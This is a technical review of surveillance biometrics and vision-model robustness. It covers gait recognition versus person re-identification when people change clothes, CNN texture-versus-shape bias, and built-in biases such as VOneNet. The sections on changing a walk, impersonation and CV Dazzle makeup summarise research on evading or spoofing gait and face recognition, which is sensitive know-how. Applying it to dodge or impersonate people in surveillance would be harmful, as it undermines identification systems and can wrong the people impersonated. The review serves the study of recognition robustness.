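The clothes-changing image datasets described earlier can't show whether gait recognition works better than re-identification, because a single image contains no movement. *An In-depth Exploration of Person Re-identification and Gait Recognition in Cloth-Changing Conditions* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCPG, a video dataset made for this comparison. Two outdoor and eight indoor cameras filmed 200 volunteers, each in seven outfits. The researchers provided 13 tops, eight pairs of trousers or shorts, and five bags. They trained the systems on 100 people and tested them on the other 100.

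The volunteers did not change their shoes, so the researchers made extra versions of the videos with the face, the shoes or both greyed out. They compared four re-identification networks, which used colour video, with five gait networks, which used silhouettes. The table gives the range of rank-1 accuracy.

| Input | All clothes changed | Only top changed | Only trousers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
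| Colour video | 88–90% | 89–93% | 91–96% |
| Colour video, face hidden | 84–88% | 87–93% | 87–93% |
| Colour video, shoes hidden | 61–69% | 67–76% | 79–86% |
| Colour video, face and shoes hidden | 55–65% | 60–74% | 79–84% |
| Silhouettes, four standard networks | 69–78% | 75–85% | 78–86% |
| Silhouettes, one tuned network | 84.7% | 88.4% | 89.4% |

Re-identification networks seem to recognise people better than gait networks do, as long as the shoes are visible. Hiding the shoes lowers re-identification accuracy by about 20 to 30 percentage points when all the other clothes change, while hiding the face lowers it by only 1 to 4. The re-identification networks had learned to recognise people by their shoes, the only clothing that never changed. With both face and shoes hidden, every gait network did better than every re-identification network when all the other clothes changed.

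The comparison is somewhat biased towards gait. Li and colleagues used their own experience to improve one gait network but left the re-identification networks at their default settings, and annotators removed poor silhouettes. The re-identification networks were also developed for people who keep the same clothes on. But the standard gait networks beat them even without such improvements, so gait probably does have an advantage, though a smaller one than the gap between 84.7% and 64.5% suggests.

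A system can also get the first result right and still miss many other videos of the same person. When all the clothes changed, the tuned gait network had an mAP of only 52.9%, though this was higher than the 27% to 38% for re-identification with face and shoes hidden. Li and colleagues suspect that gait networks easily find videos taken from a similar angle but miss those from other angles.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

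Gait recognition on CCPG has improved since then. When all clothes change, the method in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) reaches 92.0% under the kind of test that Li and colleagues used, and 82.8% under a second protocol that is more common in gait research. Under the second protocol, it averages 87.3% over four kinds of change, compared with 84.8% for the silhouette method in *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025).

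Skeleton methods are less accurate than silhouette methods when people change clothes, even though skeletons should be the least affected by clothing. GaitTR, which did well on CASIA-B, averages 17.5% on CCPG. *MHRGait* raised the best average for a skeleton-type method from 60.4% to 68.2%, still far below the silhouette results. The gap may be due partly to errors in locating the joints and partly to silhouettes showing the person's build.

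Recognising people from silhouettes also remains difficult when they wear coats. On SUSTech1K, an outdoor dataset of 1,050 people, *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* reports an accuracy of 91.1% for normal walking, 87.2% with a bag and 64.0% with changed clothing. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports a similar 64.8% for changed clothing. The first method's accuracy at night is only 28.2%.

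Even without disguises, gait recognition fails fairly often in realistic footage. According to *DPAGait* (2026), the Gait3D dataset has videos of 4,000 people from 39 surveillance cameras, and the GREW dataset has videos of about 26,000 people. The best of these recent methods score 78.3% on Gait3D and 81.2% on GREW. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports similar results.

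Some systems now use colour video instead of silhouettes and score higher. *BarbieGait* (2026), for example, reports 97.1% on CCVID, a dataset in which people change clothes. But CCVID shows everyone from the front, so a network can use the face. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) warns that gains from colour on another dataset, CCPG, may come from faces and shoes. *On Denoising Walking Videos for Gait Recognition* (2025) therefore uses a version of CCPG with faces and shoes masked.

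### Free throws by 120 basketball players

In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network learns to use clothes or movement when a video contains both. Their dataset, BALLER120, has 4,583 clips of free throws by 120 professional basketball players, about 38 per player. Free throws suit the question because everyone performs the same action to a similar standard, but each player has a personal routine.

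The researchers trimmed each clip to the shot itself, about 1.7 seconds on average. Software then tracked the player and removed the background. It also scaled the clips to a common size, so a player's height was not an obvious clue. The researchers made three versions of each clip: a full-colour video, a silhouette and a skeleton.

They started with three video networks that other researchers had trained to recognise actions, and trained a separate copy of each on each version of the footage to name the player. When the training and test clips had the same mix of jerseys, the version made little difference to accuracy. One of the networks, MViTv2, was right 98.6% of the time with full video, 98.4% with silhouettes and 97.8% with skeletons.

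The researchers then divided the clips so that no player wore the same jersey in both the training and test clips. The table shows the share of test clips in which each network identified the right player.

| Network | Full video | Silhouettes | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2 | 5.3% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| VideoMAEV2 | 1.3% | 84.4% | not reported |
| UniFormerV2 | 22.9% | 88.8% | not reported |

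Guessing would be right about 0.8% of the time. The full video contained the face and all the movement in the silhouettes, but the networks learned to rely on the jersey because it was an easier cue. Removing appearance from the input, a form of built-in bias, forced them to use other cues.

A further check by Lei and colleagues supports this. They trained a network on full video to tell free throws from three-point shots, and its output depended mainly on the moving parts of the body. Jerseys don't help distinguish the two shots, so the training gave no advantage to relying on them.

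#### Why retrieval looks so different

Lei and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which the network searches a gallery for the most similar clips instead of naming the player. The collapse almost disappeared in this test. MViTv2's rank-1 accuracy was 84.9% with full video, 92.6% with silhouettes and 96.3% with skeletons.

The likely reason is that the retrieval test often compares clips in which a player wears the same jersey. To name a player, the network has to connect a new jersey with a name it learned from clips of an old one. In the retrieval test, the jersey also changes between training and testing, but the probe and the gallery both come from the test clips. If a player has ten test clips in a blue jersey, five in the probe set and five in the gallery, a network that matches only the jersey's colour and number will still put the right player first.

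The 84.9% therefore doesn't show that full video works when people change clothes. The network scored 5.3% because it failed to link its embeddings to the players' names, though the embeddings still separated the players well. Full video fell further behind silhouettes on mAP, which counts all of a player's clips, scoring 57.6% against 86.1%. Some players may have worn more than one jersey in the test clips, in which case full video would tend to miss the clips in the other jersey.

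Measuring how well a system recognises a person who has changed clothes would require a third test, in which the gallery shows the person in one jersey and the probe shows them in another. Full video would probably score between 5.3% and 84.9% on this test. There is strong evidence that networks rely more on clothes than on movement, but it is uncertain how much removing appearance helps.

#### Movement or body shape?

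A silhouette also shows the player's build, so the networks might have recognised bodies rather than movements. To check this, Lei and colleagues blurred the outlines by shrinking each silhouette and enlarging it again. Accuracy fell slightly, from 98.4% to 97.0% for MViTv2, 95.5% to 92.0% for VideoMAEV2 and 95.7% to 94.8% for UniFormerV2. They conclude that the networks rely on how the player performs the shot rather than on a fixed shape.

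This conclusion is too strong. Blurring removes details such as the edge of a hairstyle, but a tall, thin player still looks tall and thin. The check also used only the easier split, in which players could wear the same jersey in training and testing.

Shuffling the frames is a better test because it keeps every body shape but destroys the order of the movement. When the researchers trained and tested on shuffled clips, VideoMAEV2's accuracy with silhouettes fell from 95.5% to 43.8%, and UniFormerV2's fell from 95.7% to 80.8%. With full video, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points. So with silhouettes, VideoMAEV2 relies heavily on the order of movement, while UniFormerV2 relies on it somewhat.

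Still images also contain much of the identifying information. An image network given only the first silhouette of each clip identified the right player 77.2% of the time. That figure reflects both the player's build and habitual stance, which the experiment can't separate.

The results may not apply to people on a street. All basketball kit has roughly the same loose cut, so a new jersey changes the colour but leaves the silhouette almost the same, whereas a long coat changes the silhouette. The main test also used players the networks had trained on, while a surveillance system usually has to recognise new people. In a further test, Lei and colleagues held out 40 players from training, and silhouettes and skeletons still mostly did better than full video.

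### Changing a walk on purpose

None of the basketball players was trying to hide. There is little direct evidence that gait is hard to disguise, although researchers often describe it that way. Mohamed, Salah and colleagues (2026), in *GaitSpoofNet*, found no video dataset of people trying to deceive gait recognition, so they used the bag and coat recordings from CASIA-B as a substitute. They trained a network to detect these recordings as attacks, with an accuracy of up to 98.4%. Such a detector could flag ordinary people carrying rucksacks as attackers.

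The closest evidence comes from people whom researchers asked to walk differently. Zou and colleagues tested several changes that anyone could make, again comparing the altered walks with a gallery of normal ones.

| Condition | DeepGaitV2 | ParsingGait |
|---|---|---|
| Hands in pockets | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Heavy bag (8–15 kg) | 72.3% | 84.2% |
| Fast walk, close to a trot | 60.7% | 74.1% |
| Thick coat and umbrella | 37.8% | 46.9% |
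| Thick coat, umbrella, bag and fast walk | 27.6% | 35.7% |

A heavy bag lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points more than an ordinary one, while walking speed had a much larger effect. As with face coverings, combining changes is most effective, and four everyday changes together caused about two thirds of searches or more to fail. The participants were following instructions and had no reason to choose the most misleading walk, so a determined evader might be harder to recognise.

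There is less evidence on footwear. *Improving Gait Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks* (Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work in which wearing either a trench coat or flip-flops could significantly reduce recognition. Flip-flops barely alter the outline of the body, so they presumably reduce recognition by changing how the person walks.

A person who changes only one feature of their walk may still be recognisable. Hanisch and colleagues used motion-capture data, which tracks markers on the body. They removed or distorted one kind of information at a time and retrained a recognition system on the altered data. They found that the data was highly redundant, so the system could still identify people from other features. Someone who takes shorter steps, for example, may still swing their arms in the same way.

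Gait seems fairly stable over time without deliberate change. *The Effect of Time on Gait Recognition Performance* reports 95% correct identification over the longest period tested until then, and that elapsed time had no significant effect in the short to medium term. But the researchers controlled what people wore, so this result doesn't show how time and new clothes together affect recognition.

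### Imitating somebody else

The most successful impersonation tested against a camera system relied on matching clothes, without copying the target's walk. Hadid and colleagues filmed 22 people in their normal clothes and in identical white overalls, then measured how often a silhouette-based system mistook one person in overalls for another.

The system's equal error rate was 4% in ordinary use, measured on 113 other people, and 28% when everyone wore overalls. When set to reject 10% of genuine users, it accepted 60% of impostors in matching clothes, and 80% when each impostor also had the build most similar to the target's. Analysing the body in ten horizontal strips reduced these rates to 15% and 20%, but made results in ordinary use slightly worse. The system is old, but the result fits Zou and colleagues' finding that silhouette networks can identify people who are standing still.

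Most tests of copied walks use motion sensors worn on the body, not cameras. *Inertial Sensor-Based Gait Recognition*, a review, cites work by Gafurov and colleagues in which minimal-effort imitation did not significantly improve an impostor's chances of being accepted, though impostors who knew which user's walk was already most like their own were a serious threat. *Robust Analytics for Video-Based Gait Biometrics* (2021) describes a 2010 experiment in which each of 50 people reached a plateau in how closely they could copy another person's walk.

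Training and feedback can help an imitator considerably. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (2023) describes an earlier test in which one imitator practised on a treadmill with software feedback. This raised the false acceptance rate from 4% to 26% across 18 users. *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (2020) found that imitation tended to work better when the imitator and the target were physically similar, and suggests that height and weight matter most.

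Imitators may not need to learn a particular person's walk. For the dictionary attack, nine people varied their speed, step length, step width and how high they lifted their thighs, which produced 178 walking patterns. Choosing the closest pattern for each target raised the false acceptance rate from 6–14% to 32–40%.

The same experiment suggests that evasion is feasible, since each person could produce about 20 distinct walks on average, and an evader needs only one that is different enough from their usual walk. Unlike a motion sensor, a camera also records the person's build, so someone using an altered walk to evade a silhouette system would probably need loose clothes as well.

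## Do convolutional networks rely on texture or on shape?

Convolutional networks use both texture and shape, and researchers disagree about which matters more, partly because their experiments measure different things. Which one a network relies on more affects how well it copes with disguise, because texture is much easier to change than shape. A van's owner can repaint it or cover it in printed film, but would have to rebuild the bodywork to give it the outline of a hatchback. Repainting the van could fool a classifier that depended on texture, but not one that depended on outline.

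Lei and colleagues' basketball networks relied mostly on jerseys, which are easier to change than movement. Researchers have also asked whether CNNs rely similarly on texture to recognise objects. Most of these studies use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Texture, local shape and global shape

Texture is a surface pattern that looks much the same wherever you sample it, such as fur, brick or honeycomb. Objects with a shape of their own, such as bottles, also become a texture when hundreds of them fill a picture.

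Local shape is the form of an object's parts and of short stretches of its contours, such as the curve of an ear or the corner of a window. Global shape is the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts. An iPod and a comic book are both rectangular, so they have similar global shapes, but the iPod's wheel and screen give it a different local shape.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues rearranged the parts of silhouettes, which destroyed the global shape but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same answers as before. When the researchers instead altered the fine detail of the contour and kept the global shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. A network can therefore use local shape without using global shape, which is the hardest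 kind to disguise.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the view, common at the time, that CNNs recognise objects mainly by their shape. They made 1,280 images whose shape and texture came from different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. To do this, they combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and car. They used style transfer, in which software repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

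They measured the result with a ratio called shape bias:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of images where the answer matches the shape, and n_t is the number where it matches the texture. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of the images, leaving 1,200 where they conflict. Suppose a network names the shape in 150 of these, the texture in 450 and something else in 600. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450), or 25%, and the 600 other answers don't affect it.

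Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People apparently found it hard to ignore shape. When the researchers told another group to do so and choose the texture, that group still showed a substantial shape bias.

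Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks favour texture because it is enough to do well on ImageNet. Their evidence includes BagNet, a modified ResNet50 that can only analyse small patches of an image and cannot use their arrangement. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its top five predictions included the right category for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for the ordinary ResNet50.

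### Training on stylised images

If the training images cause the bias, different images should change it. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicates the object, because a cat may have the brushstrokes of a seascape instead of fur. When the researchers trained and tested both networks on these images, BagNet's score fell to 10% while ResNet50 still reached 79%, so small patches are no longer enough to identify the object.

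Training on the stylised images raised ResNet50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so a CNN's built-in preference for local patterns does not force it to favour texture. But ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary photographs, counting only its best guess, fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both stylised images and ordinary photographs, then again on ordinary photographs alone, brought accuracy to 76.7%, slightly higher than the original network's.

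*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks rely mostly on texture in a cue-conflict test, while networks that also learn from text rely more on shape.

However, a network that disregards texture has not necessarily learned to use global shape. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested this with sets of three images: a photograph and two computer-generated versions with the same local patterns in a scrambled layout. The task was to pick the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. People were right 85.5% of the time, an ordinary ResNet50 69.4%, and a ResNet50 trained on stylised images only 52.6%. The stylised-image network's high shape bias seems to come mainly from local details that survive a change of style.

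Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a stricter test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores only if it recognises both objects, so local patterns alone can't produce a good result. Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score.

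Accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of how well a model recognised the anagram pairs. Two vision transformers of the same size both classified about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but one recognised 24% of the anagram pairs and the other 78%. The better one had learned from pictures paired with text.

### Three objections to the experiment

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that three features of the cue-conflict experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape.

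The textures also carried colour and pieces of shape, so an image of a boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable bits of chair. A network that answers "chair" may be using the shape of those bits. This was partly unavoidable, because man-made objects often have no distinctive surface, so the original researchers used pictures of many copies of the object instead.

The style transfer also covered the background, so the texture appeared all over the image and the shape only once. This favours texture in a network that combines evidence from every position. Two older results support this objection. The networks' texture bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. Baker and colleagues also filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of other objects, and a network called VGG-19 named the shape in five and the texture in four.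 That is a shape bias of 56%, compared with 17% for the closely related VGG-16 in the cue-conflict experiment. Nine answers are far too few for a reliable percentage, but the background probably made a difference.

The third objection is that the people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. This could have raised the 95.9% somewhat, but the icons alone are unlikely to explain why people kept choosing by shape after the researchers had told them not to.

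### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object to forcing a choice between conflicting cues, because a network's answer may follow the more conspicuous cue rather than the one it needs to classify ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time, left the others in agreement, and measured how much accuracy remained.

The study used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, each altered in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted its global shape, and doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid disrupted its local shape. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, suppressed texture, and converting to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people classified the photographs by choosing from a list of words, and each person saw only one version of any photograph.

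The table gives the accuracy that remained as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
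| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The standard ResNet50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into a 6-by-6 grid and the pieces were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied only on texture should have lost little accuracy.

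People did much better with photographs shuffled in a 3-by-3 grid than with the scrambled silhouettes in Baker and colleagues' experiment. A shuffled photograph still shows fur, colour and whole ears, while a silhouette has only an outline. People may prefer to use global shape, but they can recognise objects without it when other cues are available.

Modern training more than doubled ResNet50's score on the 6-by-6 grid without any change to its design. A possible reason is training on images with a rectangle pasted in from another photograph. Of the twelve networks tested, the eight that kept 44% or more had all trained this way, and the four that kept 42% or less had not. This training rewards a network for recognising an object from a fragment, so it may have prepared the networks for shuffled images in particular. But the networks differ in many other ways, and the researchers compiled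 the paper's list of training settings from scattered sources.

Reliance on texture also depends on what the training images show. A network of the same design lost much more accuracy when texture was suppressed if it had learned to classify aerial photographs, in which categories such as farmland look like textures.

### Problems with the suppression test

The texture and shape alterations were probably not equally severe, which would make the comparison between them unfair. By the study's own measures of contrast and fine detail, the filter left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling the image in a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape. ResNet50 might have lost far more than 20% of its accuracy if the filter had removed most of the texture, but a stronger filter would also have blurred the contours.

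Shuffling also creates false edges wherever two unrelated pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied these edges onto unshuffled images.

| Network and grid | Borders only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training, 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet50, standard training, 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet50, modern training, 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2, 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% |

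The researchers point out that shuffling does more harm than the borders alone, so false edges can't explain the whole result. But for the standard ResNet50, the borders alone account for 40% to 50% of the lost accuracy. The researchers did not run this check on the 6-by-6 grid, which produced the 28%. If the borders had a similar effect there, rearranging local shape caused only a little more than half of the loss.

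Using 16 broad categories also made texture look less important, because telling a dog from a truck rarely requires the fine detail that is often needed to tell dog breeds apart. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the standard network kept an average of only 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed, and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories.

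Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the unequal damage. They point out that measures of shape such as the ones behind the 18% compare edges position by position, so moving a whole picture by five pixels lowers them sharply even though the object is just as easy to recognise. Their alternative measures how much an alteration blurs the differences between categories:

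damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, calculated from simple image features and not from a neural network. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the damage is 0.4.

The researchers suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by bending the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. When the two distortions damaged the image equally, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the bending. This reverses the earlier result and suggests that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

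The matching may not be the main reason for the reversal. In a preliminary test without it, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from bending, and ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with bending. Unlike shuffling, bending does not create false edges, and it keeps neighbouring parts next to each other. Blur weakens contours as well as texture. The choice of alteration can therefore determine which cue seems more important, and neither study settles whether CNNs rely more on texture or on shape.

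### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. People identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People had recognised almost all the texture pictures before style transfer, so the transfer probably caused much of the difficulty. People's strong shape bias may arise partly because they could not tell what the texture was.

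The formula also does not account for how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second names each ten times as often. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture.

The test also allows only 16 categories. If a network's best guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, and rabbit is not one of the 16, the test records "cat". With all 1,000 categories allowed, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% on average, and neither in the remaining three quarters.

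Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images. Half the categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and appear as white contours on black. The others have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. Each cue gets its own score:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

N is the number of images, and r_i is the position of the right category in the network's ranking of all 1,000. If the right category comes first, second and fourth for three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58.

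| Network | Shape score | Texture score | Shape bias in the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| ResNet50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet50, trained on ordinary and stylised images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| ResNet50, trained on images altered to mislead it | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The ordinary ResNet50 uses shape and texture about equally well in this test. The network in the last row had by far the highest shape bias of the four but used shape less well than the ordinary ResNet50, so the ratio can be misleading.

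The new test has weaknesses too. Shape and texture scores come from different categories, so the scores of 0.56 and 0.57 may reflect how hard each set of images is as well as how the network works. When the researchers used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, the expected effects of training mostly disappeared. They validated the test partly by checking that training meant to promote shape raised the preference for it. This assumes that the training works as intended, which the results of Wen and colleagues give reason to doubt, at least for global shape.

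### Preferring a cue and depending on it

These methods measure different properties, so their results can differ without contradicting one another. Cue conflict measures which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes. Suppression measures how much accuracy a network loses when one cue becomes weaker and the others still indicate the same class. The separate scores measure how well a network performs with only one cue.

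A network can favour texture over shape without depending on texture to recognise objects. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each category and picks the one with the most. A cat's fur provides 3 units of evidence for "cat", and its shape provides 2. If the cat is shown with an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 3 units and "cat" gets 2, so the network picks "elephant". If this happens in every image where texture and shape conflict, the network's shape bias is 0%. But if the cat has no visible texture, its shape still provides 2 units and no other category has any, so the network picks "cat", and removing texture doesn't reduce its accuracy.

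The network could also depend on both cues. If it needed at least 4 units before giving an answer, losing either cue would make it fail.

These experiments suggest that someone trying to mislead a CNN would achieve more by adding a false texture than by removing the real one. Plain paint mostly removes texture, as in the suppression tests, and a standard ResNet50 often still recognises an object from its remaining cues. When a surface imitates something else, its texture conflicts with the object's shape, and the same network tends to follow the texture. All of the experiments edited image files and used broad categories of object, so they can't show how often a real repainted vehicle would be misclassified.

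## Do built-in biases resist deliberate change better than learned features?

A built-in bias resists deliberate change best when it keeps the changeable information out of the system. Lei and colleagues' networks could recognise basketball players from their silhouettes after the players changed jerseys, because a silhouette contains no colours or numbers. Most other built-in biases bring small or uneven gains, and these often come partly from other causes, such as added noise or more varied training images.

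Designers can build in a bias in three ways.

- **Fixed filters:** the designer sets the first steps of the processing, and training leaves them alone.
- **Constraints on architecture:** training still sets the weights, but the layout of the network makes some features easier to learn than others.
- **Stripped inputs:** software removes colour, texture or other changeable details before the network processes the image. Some designs do this only during training.

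The kind of change also matters, because a built-in bias can help with one kind and do nothing for another. Noise, blur and fog are random corruptions that nobody has aimed at the system. Cosmetic changes, such as makeup or a repainted van, replace part of the surface with something a person has chosen by eye. Optimised attacks use patterns computed to fool a model. Most experiments on built-in biases have tested only corruptions and very faint optimised attacks.

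### Light and dark rectangles

In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published the best-known face detector with hand-designed features. It moves a window across the image at many sizes and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside the window. One comparison relies on the eyes usually being darker than the cheeks below them. Suppose the eye rectangle has an average brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, the cheek rectangle averages 140, and the threshold for the difference is 40. The difference is 80, so the test passes. If dark paint lowers the cheeks to 70, the difference falls to 10 and the test fails.

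The detector runs many such tests in stages. Each stage adds up the weighted results of its tests, and the detector discards any window that scores too low. One failed test may not matter, but makeup that removes or reverses several contrasts can push the total below the limit. Viola and Jones trained the detector on example faces to choose the rectangles and set the thresholds, but they built in the kind of feature, which could measure only differences in brightness between rectangles.

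The artist Adam Harvey took advantage of this in 2010 with CV Dazzle, a style of makeup and asymmetric hair that breaks up the usual light and dark areas of a face. It had some success against the face detectors common at the time, but it makes the wearer conspicuous to people.

That success is weak evidence about detectors that learn their own features. Harvey could work by eye because the Viola-Jones detector's rules were simple and well known. A CNN learns many features, and its training photographs usually include beards, hard shadows, heavy makeup and partly covered faces, so it is less likely to depend on a few contrasts. Unoptimised paint also does little to disrupt modern face matching, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues showed with a random pattern. But a CNN can have weaknesses that nobody would find by eye, and optimised patterns exploit them.

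Learned features also seem to cope better when the face itself changes. In the plastic surgery tests that Rathgeb and colleagues revisited, ArcFace did far better than the best method from 2010. The 2010 methods relied largely on hand-designed features or simple statistics. But ArcFace also learned from far more photographs, so the kind of feature may not explain the whole gap.

### Filters copied from the visual cortex

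*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced VOneNet, which combines fixed filters with learned ones. It replaces the first block of a CNN with a model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The researchers had noticed that CNNs whose internal values better predicted the activity of neurons in this area in monkeys were also harder to fool with faint attacks.

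The fixed block has 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. It produces a large value where the image contains an edge or stripes of matching width and direction. The researchers took the range of widths, directions and sizes from measurements of monkeys' neurons. The block sets negative values to zero for half of the filters. For the other half, it combines two copies of the filter, one shifted by a quarter of a stripe cycle, so that the result barely changes when an edge moves slightly.

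The block then adds random noise to every value, with more noise for larger values, because real neurons also respond a little differently each time. The rest of the network trains on ImageNet in the usual way.

The table compares a VOneNet based on ResNet50 with an ordinary ResNet50 and with two networks that use special training instead of fixed filters. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults, and the attacks are white-box.

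| Network | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| VOneNet without the noise | 74.3% | 41.5% | 20.5% |
| ResNet50, trained on attacked images | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| ResNet50, trained on noisy and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

VOneNet correctly classified about three times as many attacked images as ResNet50 did, and it lost much less accuracy on unaltered images than the network trained on attacks. On corrupted images, it was hardly better than ResNet50.

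Removing the noise from VOneNet eliminates nearly 90% of its gain against attacks, but noise does not explain the whole effect. When Dapello and colleagues averaged accuracy over corrupted and attacked images, VOneNet scored 18 percentage points higher than ResNet50. The fixed filters alone added about 3 points, and the same noise in an ordinary ResNet50 added less than half of the 18, so the filters and noise work better together than separately.

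Noise can make a network look robust merely by disrupting the attacker's gradient calculations. To guard against this, the researchers averaged the gradient over ten random samples at every step of the attack. When they switched the noise off during the attack, more than half of the robustness gain remained, which suggests that training with noise had taught the later layers to use more stable features.

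The changes these attacks make to an image are far too faint to work as a pattern someone could wear. When the attacks limited the change to each pixel, the limit was at most 1 brightness level out of 255, far less than the errors that printing introduced in Sharif and colleagues' tests. Stronger attacks eventually reduced VOneNet's accuracy to zero.

Dapello and colleagues did not test patches or makeup, and there is no obvious reason why these filters would help against either. A Gabor filter produces much the same value for a painted line as for the edge of a nose, even when the filter is fixed so that training cannot change it.

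### Combining features over a wider area

A designer can also leave the filters alone and change how the network combines their results. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) did this with a trained CNN, ResNeXt-50, in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*. Max pooling shrinks a map of features by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The researchers spread out the positions it compares, so that a three-by-three window skips every other position and spans a five-by-five area. This is meant to make the network depend more on overall shape and less on fine texture. They kept all the convolutional weights fixed and trained only the final layer on each new set of images.

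The table gives the accuracy of this design, the standard network and an earlier design that spreads out the convolutions instead.

| Images | Standard | Wider pooling | Wider convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
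| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Wider pooling helped with only two of the six sets. Sawada and colleagues describe the improvement on shape-dominated images as consistent, but accuracy fell slightly on sketches, which contain almost no texture.

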